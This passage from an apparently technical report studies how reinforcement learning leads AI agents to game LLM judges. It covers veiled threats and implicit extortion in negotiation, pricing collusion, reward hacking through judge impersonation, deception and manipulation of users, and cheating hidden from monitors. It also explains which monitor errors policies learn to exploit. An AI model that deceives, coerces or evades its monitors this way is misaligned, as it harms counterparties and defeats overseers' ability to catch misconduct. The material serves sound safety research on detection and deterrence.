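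In the shipment example, suppose the seller always asks for 70 of the 80. It never mentions the shipment. If the buyer insists on an even split, the seller politely agrees, and the buyer's shipment then turns up late. The delay costs the buyer 50 and the seller 5. A buyer trained with GRPO would learn as follows:

1. It tries both responses. Accepting the seller's demand leaves it with 10 and a shipment that arrives on time. Insisting on an even split gives it 40 from the trade but costs it 50 through the delay, for a total of −10.
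2. In a group of eight negotiations, it might insist seven times and accept once. The average reward is −7.5, so accepting gets an advantage of about +2.65 and insisting gets −0.38.
3. Training makes accepting more likely. Without the delays, insisting would have earned 40 and accepting would have had an advantage of −2.65, so the seller has exactly reversed the lesson.
4. After enough updates the buyer nearly always accepts, and the seller hardly ever has to delay anything.

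The practice costs the seller less as the buyer accepts more often. If the buyer accepts a fraction c of the time, the seller earns 70c + 35(1 − c) on average, because each punished even split brings in 40 − 5. That exceeds the 40 from honest bargaining once c is above one in seven. With a buyer that accepts 10% of the time, the seller earns 38.5, which is 1.5 less per negotiation than honest bargaining. With a buyer that accepts 95% of the time, it earns 68.25. The seller could avoid the early loss by first rewarding buyers who accept, then replacing the rewards with delays once accepting is a habit.

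A human buyer might notice the pattern and refuse on principle, hoping the seller will give up. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding that response because resisting helps only once the seller changes its behaviour, perhaps long after training has moved the buyer towards accepting. More sophisticated planning alone does not solve the problem. A buyer that correctly predicts a late shipment after every even split will also accept the demand, unless it recognizes that the seller is delaying shipments because buyers respond to delays. A seller that punishes and one with an unreliable warehouse can look the same to the buyer for quite a while.

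The buyer learns from the delays only if its reward includes the shipment. If the developer scored only the price of the current deal, insisting would still earn 40. A buyer whose policy never changes can't be steered this way either, although its operators might notice that tough bargaining seems to be followed by bad luck and change its instructions.

A similar condition applies to the seller, and it matters more to a developer worried about what profit training teaches. If GRPO rewards the seller for one negotiation at a time, delaying the shipment after an even split lowers its reward from 40 to 35, and the buyer's later concessions don't make up for this because they fall in other negotiations. Training would therefore discourage implicit extortion. But if the reward covers ten successive negotiations with the same learning buyer, extortion can raise it. If three delays are enough to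 make the buyer accept, the seller earns 3 × 35 + 7 × 70 = 595 instead of 400. Even if it took eight delays, the seller would earn 420.

The language-model experiments in this section all rewarded single negotiations, so their agents had no incentive to learn this. Commercial agents often deal with the same suppliers and customers for years. A company that rewarded its agents for profit over a whole relationship would create that incentive, probably without thinking of it as a safety decision. A judge that read each negotiation separately would see a seller make a demand and then willingly settle for less.

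### Pricing algorithms that seem to punish

Companies that set prices against the same competitor every day are already in repeated dealings of this kind. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated them with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge, given the prices that both firms charged last time. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

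new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next period)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Because of δ, an algorithm can learn to give up some profit now if doing so leads to higher prices later. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of repetitions, they typically charged well above the competitive price and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge.

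To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts temporarily. If so, these very simple learners had learned to discipline each other solely by imposing costs.

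Later work has cast serious doubt on that explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then switched learning off and examined what each had learned. Prices were again high, averaging about 1.78 where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs when the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, but it also fell in 960 pairs when they forced one to raise its price to the monopoly level. A firm that wanted to keep prices high would have no reason to punish a price increase. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two algorithms returned to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so their return to it after a price cut is not a sign of forgiveness.

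The supposed punishment also fails to deter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each frozen algorithm and found that a rival could raise its profit by 17.5% on average by departing from the high prices. The one-period price cut used in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but there were better departures that the algorithms had not found. When the researchers paired algorithms from different training runs, coordination fell by 80%. An algorithm that had learned a general rule of punishing price cuts should have been able to apply it to an unfamiliar rival.

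Calvano and colleagues can partly answer this, because they had reported that in about half of their sessions neither algorithm could gain by departing from its usual behaviour. Their critics don't dispute this figure for the original experiment, but in 1,023 of the critics' own 1,024 pairs, at least one algorithm could gain by departing. A theoretical paper, *Learning to Charge More* (2025), gives conditions under which Q-learning leads to high prices without punishment, and others under which it leads to a permanent return to competitive prices after any cut. High prices are therefore poor evidence of punishment. Researchers have since studied language models that set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues asked whether such models reason about the risk of price wars and respond to competitors' past prices as a punishing firm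 would.

Even if the punishment were real, it would be mild. In the replication, a forced cut made the rival's price fall by 0.30 on average, from 1.78 to almost exactly the competitive price. The rival stopped cooperating but did not inflict losses beyond those of normal competition. If competition is the baseline, this is closer to walking away from a deal than to delaying someone's shipment. The arrangement mainly harms customers, who pay more while it lasts.

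Brown and MacKay, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, describe something much closer to implicit extortion. In their economic model, one firm's algorithm can change prices faster than its rival can, and the firm commits it to a fixed rule for several periods. The firm's best rule makes high prices the rival's most profitable choice, even if the rival cares only about its immediate profit and could never have sustained a cartel. Compared with full collusion, the faster firm can earn more and customers can end up worse off. Simulations quickly reach the same result when the rival sets its prices with a learning rule.

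This supports half of the worry about implicit extortion. A learner that follows its profits can be led, without any messages, by a rule that makes some choices costly. But the coercive rule came from solving for the most profitable rule, not from an agent's trial and error, so the model doesn't show whether a negotiator trained for profit would find such a rule by itself.

### What the agents had to threaten with

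None of the trained language models described here had anything like the seller's hold over the shipment. They could only name prices, write messages and leave. A threat in that setting is a bluff about something outside the negotiation, and an opponent that hasn't been told of any such thing has little reason to believe it. The lack of documented threats is therefore weak evidence that training for profit is safe. It would be stronger evidence if agents with real leverage over each other had not used it.

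In the scheduling study by Smith and colleagues, agents told to coerce often got their way, which suggests that training could reinforce such threats. But the same threats often led to no meeting, so a reward that heavily penalised failure could favour normal negotiation. The study also doesn't show how often an agent would make these threats without instructions.

The case for expecting coercion is a fairly good inference from several experiments, but it is less secure than the case for expecting deception, which researchers have measured directly in trained agents. The buyers and sellers in these experiments learned whatever their opponents gave in to. When an opponent could be persuaded to go past its own limit, they learned to ask for too much, and when software prevented that, they learned to open low and keep pressing. An opponent that depends on a shipment gives in to threats about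 the shipment, so an agent could learn to make them. A developer who has trained an agent only on ordinary haggling, and has seen no threats, should hesitate to assume that the agent will behave as well once a customer depends on it for something else.

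## Which of a judge's errors training finds and exploits

Many of a judge's errors may never matter, even when an agent has a reason to threaten, because the agent never writes the messages that would trigger them. A developer first needs to know whether training is likely to lead the agent to write such messages. Researchers have tested this mostly on judges of mathematics, where a program can check whether the judge was right.

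### Exposure

Language models that mark mathematics sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict which of these flaws a model would learn to exploit when a judge's verdict was its only reward. GRPO can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied the two rates and called the product the pattern's exposure. Multiplying again by the number of samples shows how often each update would reward the pattern at the start of training:

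rewarded samples per update = samples × share with the pattern × judge's miss rate

In one run with 256 samples per update, the untrained policy answered "{" 2.46% of the time and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, which gives about 4.3 rewarded samples per update. The policy wrote "Thought process:" only 0.66% of the time and the judge accepted it on 86% of problems, which gives about 1.5. Training exploited "{" first, at update 40, as the larger number of rewarded samples suggested, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

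The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the study's 14 patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting models so that every pattern had each share once. This kept a pattern's frequency independent of how often the judges missed it. The researchers recorded the exposures, then did 36 main runs of 300 updates with seven judges, including three runs without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

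Training exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest miss rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher miss rate or the higher starting frequency. In all six runs, training first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

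The same results give some support to the view that a good enough judge works. In the main runs, the policy adopted no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded samples per update. One judge, xVerify, accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. But overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judges were safe. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

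Blocking the winning pattern delayed exploitation only slightly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the original winning pattern, training exploited a different one, 10 updates later than in the original run in one case and 20 updates later in the other.

Exposure predicts which flaw training exploits first better than it predicts when the exploitation happens. In the main runs, halving the exposure roughly doubled the time to exploitation, but those runs all used the same training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which small models could cheat on programming tasks. A model that cheated more often at the start could take much longer than one that cheated less to reach the point where half its answers were cheating. Models reached that point sooner when training sampled more answers per problem or ordered the problems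 from easy to hard.

### Why it happened only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues split their problems by how often the untrained policy solved them, which was about 17% of the time on the hard set and 76% on the easy set. The policy learned to exploit the judges only on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common, although the judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed answers in both sets.

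The difference comes from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, so that those get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

The formula and the examples below use the sample standard deviation, so each advantage is about 6% smaller than in the earlier shipment examples. An accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.47 if the judge accepts only one answer in eight, and +0.54 if it accepts six in eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on a hard problem as on an easy one.

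On easy problems, training can also make a pattern less common even though the judge often accepts it. A rejected answer gets a negative advantage, so a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers on average. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time becomes more common where the average is 22% and slightly less common where it is 65%, though its exposure is the same in both cases. When the researchers adjusted exposure for the group average, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better.

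Other evidence links cheating to difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five existing models puzzles such as Wordle in which they could cheat, and most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. In the training runs of *Countdown-Code*, cheating rose sharply just as the models' legitimate performance stopped improving or began to fall. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues went through a similar phase when its low offers kept failing.

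### How a second flaw takes over

Exposure describes the untrained policy, so it can't predict everything that happens after the first flaw has spread. In the run where "{" spread first, the policy began exploiting "Thought process:" only 10 updates later, and by update 300 that phrase had replaced "{". The same calculation of advantages explains why.

At the start, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers. It accepted "Thought process:" more often (86%) than "{" (69%), so an average "Thought process:" gained more. But the policy wrote "{" almost four times as often, so most of the reinforcement went to "{". Once "{" filled most of each group, the group's average acceptance rose towards 69%, and another "{" was no longer well above average. "Thought process:" still was, so training then favoured it, the flaw that the judge missed more often.

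A second flaw can take over only if the policy keeps producing it. In another run, the judge missed one planted pattern 90% of the time and the winning pattern 61% of the time, but the policy had stopped writing the pattern the judge missed more often, and the winner stayed in place. Training that converges quickly on one flaw can therefore accidentally protect a judge from a worse one.

### Errors that nobody planted

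Planting flaws makes an experiment easier to control, but it does not show whether training would find a judge's natural errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied 12 pairings of a policy and a judge on school mathematics problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution without a reference answer, and the policy's only reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was correct.

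The table shows five of the pairings, all with the smaller policy. Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured before training. Depth is how far the judge's error rate moved from its starting value (0) towards accepting every wrong answer (1).

| Judge | Judge quality | Answers accepted, before and after | True accuracy, before and after | Depth |
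|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing. Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31. Such errors resemble a veiled threat much more than a lone bracket does, because no surface feature reveals them.

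Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward to check whether the policies could improve in so short a run. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judges' errors explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy's gain of 0.022 was too small to distinguish from zero, so its earlier failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But their errors do explain its collapse to 0.09, since its accuracy barely changed when the reward was correct.

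Better judges tended to be exploited less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 between judge quality and depth of exploitation across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size was a reasonable guide within a family of models but a poor one across families, as the last three rows of the table show.

Larger models exploit natural errors too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept climbing. The policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete.

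Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The errors also carried over to judges not used in training. Even a panel of three models that had to agree unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate, since a judge can't wrongly accept a correct answer. When the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points.

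The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score, without reinforcement learning. In a code-review system, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. These defaults were slightly closer to human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the system kept the change.

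### The gap between policy and judge

A company will often have to judge its newest agent with an older or cheaper model. If exploitation depends only on the judge's quality, the company can test a judge once and keep using it. If it depends on how much more capable the agent is than the judge, a judge that was safe last year may fail against this year's agent.

Wang tried to separate the effect of the judge itself from that of its lead over the policy by comparing pairings chosen in advance. The 3B Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If the lead mattered more, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, but the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison gave a similar result, which suggests that the judge itself matters more. Gao and colleagues also saw little difference between two policy sizes.

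The question is still open because twelve pairings were too few to separate the explanations statistically, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as strong as the policy. The one judge smaller than its policy was not a clean test, since it solved the problems about as well and came from a different model family. Kenton and colleagues used a judge that the policy soon surpassed, and exploitation came faster when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning. But weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens its gap with the policy, so this result fits either explanation.

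### When an error pays more than honest work

Training doesn't always make a judge's natural errors more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs, rewarding those that passed a standard set of tests. The tests were lenient, with about three per task, and some wrong programs passed. In the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed a much stricter set of tests was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late. An audit before training had predicted quite well which tasks would reward wrong programs, but training did not make those programs more common. After 400 updates, the model was 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks than one trained with the stricter tests.

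A wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one, so GRPO favors neither when both appear in a group. Suppose a group contains seven correct answers to a mathematics problem and one flawed answer that the judge accepts. All eight get a reward of 1, so the flawed answer has an advantage of 0. In negotiation, a threat that the judge misses can earn more than an honest deal. If seven sellers reach an even split for 40 and one gets 70 with a missed threat, the threat has an advantage of +2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight. When a mathematics problem is easy, training doesn't favor flawed answers because honest ones already earn full marks, but even a seller that always succeeds at honest bargaining can earn more with a threat.

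*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions and answer health questions. Its reward was a judge's score for quality plus a bonus whenever the answer contained a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, so even a good answer could earn more by including the feature. The model learned to exploit six of the eight bonuses, the earliest at update 68 and the latest at update 478. The researchers think it did not learn the other two because it hardly ever produced those features, which fits the idea of exposure.

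In the six successful cases, training generally found a feature sooner if it often appeared in good answers early on. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took longest on both tasks. Once training had found a feature, its growth depended mainly on how easily the model could produce it, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference. If threats behave the same way, agents should learn soonest the ones that fit naturally into competent bargaining, such as a polite remark about shipping delays rather than an insult.

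### Exposure applied to threats

The following invented figures illustrate how exposure would work for the seller in the shipment example. Each update draws on 256 negotiations. The untrained seller occasionally makes veiled threats, such as worried remarks about the port, and makes open threats somewhat more often. Very rarely, it coerces through its actions by delivering late without explanation, a form of implicit extortion that a judge reading only the messages always misses.

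| Kind of coercion | Share of dialogues | Miss rate | Rewarded samples per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled threats | 2% | 40% | 2.05 |
| Open threats | 5% | 1% | 0.13 |
| Coercion by action | 0.1% | 100% | 0.26 |

On these numbers, the seller would learn veiled threats first. Open threats are more common, but the judge catches nearly all of them. Veiled threats have an exposure of 2.05, just above the lowest at which the policy exploited a flaw in the main mathematics runs. If the timing of those runs also carried over, the seller would learn veiled threats after about 130 updates, or 34,000 negotiations, slightly more than the whole run by Liu and colleagues. The exposures in the table hold only if every threat works. If buyers gave in to only 80% of veiled threats, the exposure of those threats would be 1.64, and a run of that length might end before the seller learned them.

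Coercion by action could take over later, because the judge flags 60% of veiled threats but no late deliveries. But the seller gets credit for it only if the reward covers repeated dealings with the same buyer. At a rate of 0.1%, it also appears in only about one update in four, and it might disappear altogether as veiled threats spread. When Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns and the second later took over, its exposure had started between 0.89 and 1.46, well above the 0.26 for coercion by action.

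The size of the penalty could change this order. In the mathematics runs, a rejected answer scored 0, the same as an honest failure. A penalty of 70 would likewise give a flagged threat a score of 0 by cancelling the seller's profit. With that penalty, in a difficult negotiation where the other seven dialogues in the group are one even split and six failures to agree, a veiled threat gets an advantage of +2.11 if the judge misses it and −0.35 if the judge flags it. If the judge misses 40% of veiled threats, their average advantage is +0.63, so they spread. With a penalty of 100, a flagged threat scores −30, which is worse than failing to agree. Its advantage drops to −1.66 and the average to −0.15, so veiled threats become rarer. Coercion by action is then the only kind in the table that training favours, and its exposure may be too low for an ordinary run to find it.

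But a judge that misses 40% of veiled threats overall can miss some wordings far more often than others. Lyu and colleagues audited exact strings because a judge's miss rate for one string could differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points. Suppose the judge misses one remark about the port 90% of the time. In an ordinary group with five even splits and two failures, that remark has an average advantage of +1.22, even with a penalty of 100. Training would then favour it while making other veiled threats rarer.

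No experiment has tested exposure in conditions close to these. Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, planted flaws, answers that a program could check, and a judge that provided the only reward. Kenton and colleagues show that larger models also exploit errors nobody planted, but they did not measure exposure, and their judge was also the only source of reward apart from formatting rules. Wang, Hao and colleagues used open-ended tasks and a second source of reward, but they built the flaw into the reward.

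Measuring exposure would also be much harder for threats. Lyu and colleagues could count flawed answers with simple text rules and confirm with a program that they were wrong. A veiled threat has no fixed wording, and a developer would need some way other than the judge to recognize the ones it misses before counting them. If 0.1% of dialogues were coercive, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four, and each would look like a polite conversation followed by a late delivery.

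## When a penalty changes behaviour and when it only hides it

A penalty can reduce flags either because the agent stops threatening or because it keeps threatening in forms the judge misses. Exposure helps to predict which of a judge's errors the agent will find during training, but in the mathematics experiments the judge's verdict was the only reward, so a flawed answer could never earn more than a good one. Experiments on lying, flattery and cheating are closer to the seller's situation, and in them models have sometimes stopped the behaviour and sometimes learned to hide it.

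### Filtering out what a judge objects to

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this won approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers then used a language model judge to filter problematic outputs from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation than before.

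The agent learns nothing from a dialogue that the developer filters out, whereas it learns from a penalized one to avoid whatever the judge flagged. Neither method lowers the reward for threats the judge misses. If the developer removes every flagged dialogue from a group of the seller's dialogues, a missed threat at 70 still has the highest score among those that remain.

Later work put judges into the reward. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing a model for signs of cheating in its visible reasoning can lead it to hide its intent and keep cheating. That result made many researchers wary of training against any judge, but it did not establish how good a judge would have to be, or how training would have to work, for the model to stop cheating instead.

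### An experiment with nearly the same payoffs

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this question for lies. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, one truthful answer and one that the background contradicts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened recently. The background includes a log entry about the app recommending unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

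The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a judge. It was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes an answer. The judge then helped to label the other 95%. Cundy and Gleave assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie when they don't notice it, and that every answer the judge flags goes to an expensive labeller who knows the truth. This gives three rewards, each with a counterpart in the shipment example:

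| Answer | Reward | Seller's counterpart | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 | Threat the judge misses | 70 |
| Truth | 1 | Even split | 40 |
| Detected lie | −1 | Threat the judge flags | −30 |

The ratio of gain to penalty is almost the same for lies and for the seller's threats. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, and detection subtracts 3. An undetected threat earns the seller an extra 30, and detection subtracts 100. Under the deterrence condition, lies stop being worthwhile once the judge catches more than 33% of them, and threats once it catches more than 30%. False alarms do not affect the threshold for lies, because the expensive labeller clears any honest answer that the judge flags.

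Cundy and Gleave used the rewards to simulate choices between the two answers to each question. An undetected lie was chosen over the truth 73% of the time. The paper gives 5% for a detected lie, although its formula gives about 12%. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these choices, then used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, against that reward model. Training covered 150,000 answers in groups of eight. GPT-4o then labelled the trained model's answers to new questions as deceptive or not. Its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

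The results depended sharply on the judge's detection rate. With a judge that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the original Llama model. With a judge that caught 57%, the trained model lied in 93%. The switch happened at a detection rate somewhere between 60% and 75%, though the paper gives different figures in different places. Below that point, deception rates exceeded 85% and the judge used in training missed nearly all the lies.

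### Why catching more than half the lies was not enough

According to the deterrence condition, a judge that catches 57% of lies should have deterred lying. At that rate, a lie picked at random earns an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29, against 1 for the truth. Even the simulated labellers preferred the lie in only about 38% of pairs. But the trained model did not pick its lies at random. GRPO sampled eight answers to each question and compared their rewards, so the model could learn which lies tended to escape detection, as in the problem of the least detected threat. The detection rate for the lies it told fell far below 57%.

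The way GRPO scales rewards also makes deterrence harder. Suppose a group contains seven truthful answers and one lie. The lie gets an advantage of +2.47 if the judge misses it and −2.47 if the judge catches it, whatever the size of the penalty, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In such a group, the lie becomes less likely on average only if the judge catches more than half of lies like it. The same is true of one threat among seven even splits, so the detection rate needed to deter threats rises from 30% to 50%. Skipping the division by the standard deviation restores the lower threshold. GRPO's scaling may explain part of the gap between one third and the 60% to 75% that Cundy and Gleave observed.

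Their policy was also at a disadvantage because it never received the judge's verdicts. It received only scores from a reward model, which had to infer from labelled pairs which lies the judge had missed. When the judge caught nearly every lie, the data contained few undetected lies, and the reward model could hardly distinguish them from detected ones. To measure the effect, Cundy and Gleave trained another reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices. With this more accurate reward model, the policy became honest only when the judge caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% before. A seller trained on the combined reward gets the judge's verdict on each of its own dialogues, so it may need an even better judge.

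In a variant closer to the combined reward, nobody checked the flags, so wrongly flagged honest answers also got −1. Policies were mostly honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but deception increased again above 90%. The judge could reach such rates only by flagging many more honest answers, and at a detection rate of 99% it flagged over 10% of them. Cundy and Gleave suggest that policies learn more about the judge from these false alarms. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive policy, trained with a judge at 95%, may account for much of the increase. Still, they are a reason not to set a threat judge's threshold as low as possible.

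### Staying close to an honest model

When the judge caught about 68% of lies, the amount of deception depended on the KL penalty's multiplier. Below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as the multiplier rose. When the judge caught about 91% of lies, the multiplier made much less difference.

The negotiators described earlier had weak KL penalties by this measure, with multipliers between 0 and 0.05. Multipliers are not strictly comparable across studies, because their effect depends on the size of the rewards and on how the researchers calculate the divergence. Still, the low values suggest that a developer who copies a standard recipe for negotiation training and adds a mediocre judge may get an agent that hides its coercion instead of stopping. A strong KL penalty also helps only if the model it keeps the agent close to already behaves well.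 Cundy and Gleave started from a model that other developers had trained to be honest. They doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for training the most advanced models, where multipliers have been falling.

Deception was much less common under a different training method, DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The model produces no answers of its own during training, so it never learns how the judge would have scored them. Deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates, and one policy trained with a judge that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers. Deception rose gradually as the judge got worse, without the sudden jump, and the KL penalty had little effect. The DPO models seem to have learned how often labellers preferred lies, but not which lies escaped detection.

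A developer could train a negotiator with DPO, using pairs of recorded dialogues in which the judge has marked the threats. The agent would probably be safer but worse at negotiating, because it could learn only from negotiations that somebody has already recorded. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained learned through trial and error to open low without losing the deal, and DPO doesn't allow that kind of exploration.

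Model size had no clear effect on honesty. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all of them were mostly honest when the judge caught more than 90% of lies. Bigger models made better judges, but Cundy and Gleave expect bigger reward models to learn from fewer examples which lies the judge misses, and they don't know which effect would be stronger at larger scales.

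The experiment carries over to threats imperfectly. A lie in this dataset contradicts a text that the judge can read, while a remark about a shipment may be a threat only because of facts outside the transcript, so catching 90% of every kind of threat would be much harder. But a threat that escapes the judge earns nothing unless the buyer understands it and gives in, whereas an undetected lie automatically earned a reward of 2.

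### Random errors and patterned errors

Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate, but judges with the same rate can differ in which cases they miss. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, show how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO in three environments where bad behaviour emerges without any prompting:

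- In the coding environment, a loophole lets the model collect the reward for a correct program without solving the problem.
- In the medical environment, patients suggest a diagnosis, and the model gets half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong one.
- In the biography environment, the reward for detail is high enough that inventing facts pays.

They ran each set-up ten times with the training data in a different order each time, which matters because cheating can start early in one run and late in another.

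In the coding environment, every run without a judge ended in cheating. The researchers then penalised any answer that a judge flagged, using either a probe or Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, as the judge. Most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained against Qwen3 235B finished slightly better at solving the problems than they started, and those trained against the probe finished slightly worse. Both were far worse at it than models trained with the loophole closed.

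Wong and colleagues compared these judges with simulated ones that gave the correct verdict except in a random 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated judges with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real judges whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

The 90% judge worked because it made the average reward for cheating lower than for honesty. A cheat received 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 if flagged, so cheating averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the average penalty from false alarms. With the 70% judge, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, so that judge was too weak to deter cheating on average. Real judges that were at least as accurate did no better than the 70% judge.

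Random errors do less harm because the policy cannot learn to rely on them. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of the seller's threats. The first misses them at random, so a threat averages 70 − 90 = −20 whatever its wording. GRPO will sometimes reinforce a threat that this judge missed, but the judge will flag the same wording nine times out of ten afterwards, and those updates outweigh the earlier one. The second judge always catches nine common wordings and always misses a tenth wording. As the seller moves to that wording, the second judge's detection rate falls from 90% to zero, while the first judge's stays at 90%.

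Any learned judge's errors will follow some pattern, since it treats similar texts similarly. Random spot checks by somebody who can establish the truth come closer to the simulated judges, because the agent can't learn which dialogues will be checked. Under the rewards in the lying experiment, checking 45% of answers this way would reduce the average reward for a lie to 0.65, below the reward of 1 for honesty. Cundy and Gleave's judge sent about the same share of answers to expensive labellers when it caught 80% of lies.

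Checking nearly half of all negotiations would be expensive, but a heavier penalty would require fewer checks. The penalty can be heavy if the checks raise no false alarms, because honest sellers then never receive it. At a penalty weight of 1,000, checking a little over 3% of negotiations would in principle make the shipment threat unprofitable, if the developer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The checker would have to look beyond the transcript, for example at the seller's delivery records or at what the buyer knew about its shipment.

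### How much of the reward should come from the judge

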